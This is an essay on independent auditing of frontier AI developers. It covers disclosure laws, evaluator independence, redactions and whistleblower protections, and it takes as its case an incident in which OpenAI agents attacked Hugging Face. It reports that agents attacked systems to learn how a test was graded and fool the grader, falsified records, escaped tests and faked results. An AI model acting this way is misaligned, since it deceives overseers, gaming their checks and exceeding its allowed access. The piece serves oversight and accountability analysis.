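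The accounts also emphasised different motives. OpenAI wrote that a primary cause was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was marked so they could fool the marking system. OpenAI acknowledged later in its account that most agents already had the right answer, so the two sides differed mainly in which facts they put first.

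The emphasis still matters for preventing another incident. If agents only want answers, a developer can hide the answers better, but if they want to deceive whoever marks their work, the developer also has to protect the records that its monitors and outside investigators rely on.

### What the law makes companies disclose

OpenAI did not have to make this level of detail public, as Platformer pointed out. The main laws require companies to publish general policies and to send more sensitive information to officials:

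| Law | To the public | To the regulator | To an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | No compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
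| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Duties similar to California's | Duties similar to California's | Evidence for an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for companies that follow its Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk | The framework, model reports and serious incidents | Access for outside evaluators in many cases |

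SB 53 lets a company redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore check the redactions later, but the law doesn't require an independent check at the time. The reports sent to officials are exempt from California's public records law.

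Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a vague promise is harder to break. Regulators could counter this by setting minimum commitments that an auditor can test.

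New York's law builds on California's and also allows redactions. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The value of those audits will depend on what the auditors can see and whether companies can choose lenient auditors.

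Companies that sign the EU's Code give the European Commission's AI Office their frameworks and model reports almost in full, but they can remove sensitive commercial information, and anything that would weaken their safeguards, from the summaries they publish. The AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies. European citizens still have to trust the AI Office's judgement, but the office can examine a model without the company's invitation.

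SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would help with the next such incident, but outsiders would learn the results only if companies also had to report them.

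In September 2026, California also enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). A bill in the House of Representatives would go further by requiring security audits of the most powerful models, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

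For now, the federal arrangements depend on a voluntary pledge that leading companies signed at the White House in the autumn, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The pledge includes independent assessments of the companies' safety controls. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A deadline of a few weeks will favour evaluators the companies already know.

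### Whether evaluators can afford to be critical

As in its report on the four companies, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers had influenced the work. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after a future incident, and wrote that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Readers have some reason to believe them, because a report written to please OpenAI would be unlikely to dwell on hundreds of agents attacking another company and falsifying records.

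OpenAI influenced the work much more by choosing which questions to allow. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the investigation had covered only a small part of the events, "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. An evaluator can answer its questions honestly and still leave the public with a reassuring picture if the developer has excluded the most worrying ones.

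The terms have not improved steadily, and were more restrictive for METR and Redwood's three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

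In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are better in one important respect. OpenAI can ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

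Critics say the agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

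Better contracts can protect what an evaluator writes, but the developer can still decide not to invite that evaluator back. A law that requires audits, as Illinois's does, prevents developers from refusing all scrutiny. Such a law would help more if someone other than the developer chose the auditor and set the audit's minimum scope.

### A small circle of reviewers

The same few organisations propose the standards, carry out the reviews and staff the expert panels. METR, for example, had published a plan for investigating AI incidents before OpenAI invited it to investigate one, and its staff contributed to the auditing proposal. People who share training and assumptions may miss the same problems, and an outsider cannot easily distinguish their agreement from independent confirmation.

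Some reviewers also have closer ties to the companies. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. This work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing.

The circle is small partly because few people can do the work. A lawyer or accountant with no experience of AI could read all 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation and not know which ones mattered. But much of an audit concerns ordinary questions, such as whether staff followed a procedure or who could stop a test. Auditors from industries such as aviation and nuclear power could team up with AI specialists, similar to the consortia Brundage and colleagues suggest.

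A regulator could also give the same evidence to a second team, without showing it the first team's conclusions. If the teams disagreed, the public could be told so while the evidence remained secret.

### When secrecy protects a reputation

A company can also remove a passage to avoid embarrassment, and readers cannot tell when this has happened. OpenAI had a plausible reason to remove details of how it trained the model behind the attack, because a competitor could learn from them. The reason for keeping the number of similar incidents secret is less clear.

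That number became public through legal pressure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena in October 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the case. But the independent investigators had agreed not to examine whether the Hugging Face incident was part of a wider pattern.

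Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and that every major AI lab had identified it. The second claim has some support from METR, which had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If the problem is widespread, that is a reason for every developer, not only OpenAI, to publish its total number of such cases.

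Auditors could make it harder for companies to hide embarrassing findings by labelling each redaction with its reason and confirming that the reason is genuine. If a report said that the company had removed two passages for public safety and 30 for commercial reasons, readers would at least know why the material was missing. A regulator with the full text could then challenge the commercial redactions. That would help only if the regulator were more open than the company, and the American government keeps even its own rules for testing models secret.

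### Employees who want to warn the public

Employees often know about a danger before auditors do and can tell them where to look. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". In the same post, he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR but had not said what he did wrong.

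OpenAI gave a different account in a statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the evidence is confidential. Even if OpenAI was right, other employees may now be more cautious with auditors because they do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong.

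Ordinary whistleblower laws offer limited help because they protect people who report violations of the law, and many of the dangers that AI researchers fear are not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

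SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. It covers staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer in another department who noticed the same danger might have no protection. The law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators as recipients.

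A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in September, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

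Companies can reasonably object to unlimited disclosure, because some of what their employees know is hazardous. They have much less reason to object when employees report confidentially to an official who can lawfully read the evidence. Developers could also protect conversations with auditors by promising in the audit contract not to punish staff for answering questions within the agreed scope. The contract would have to define that scope so that employees could tell in advance which answers were protected.
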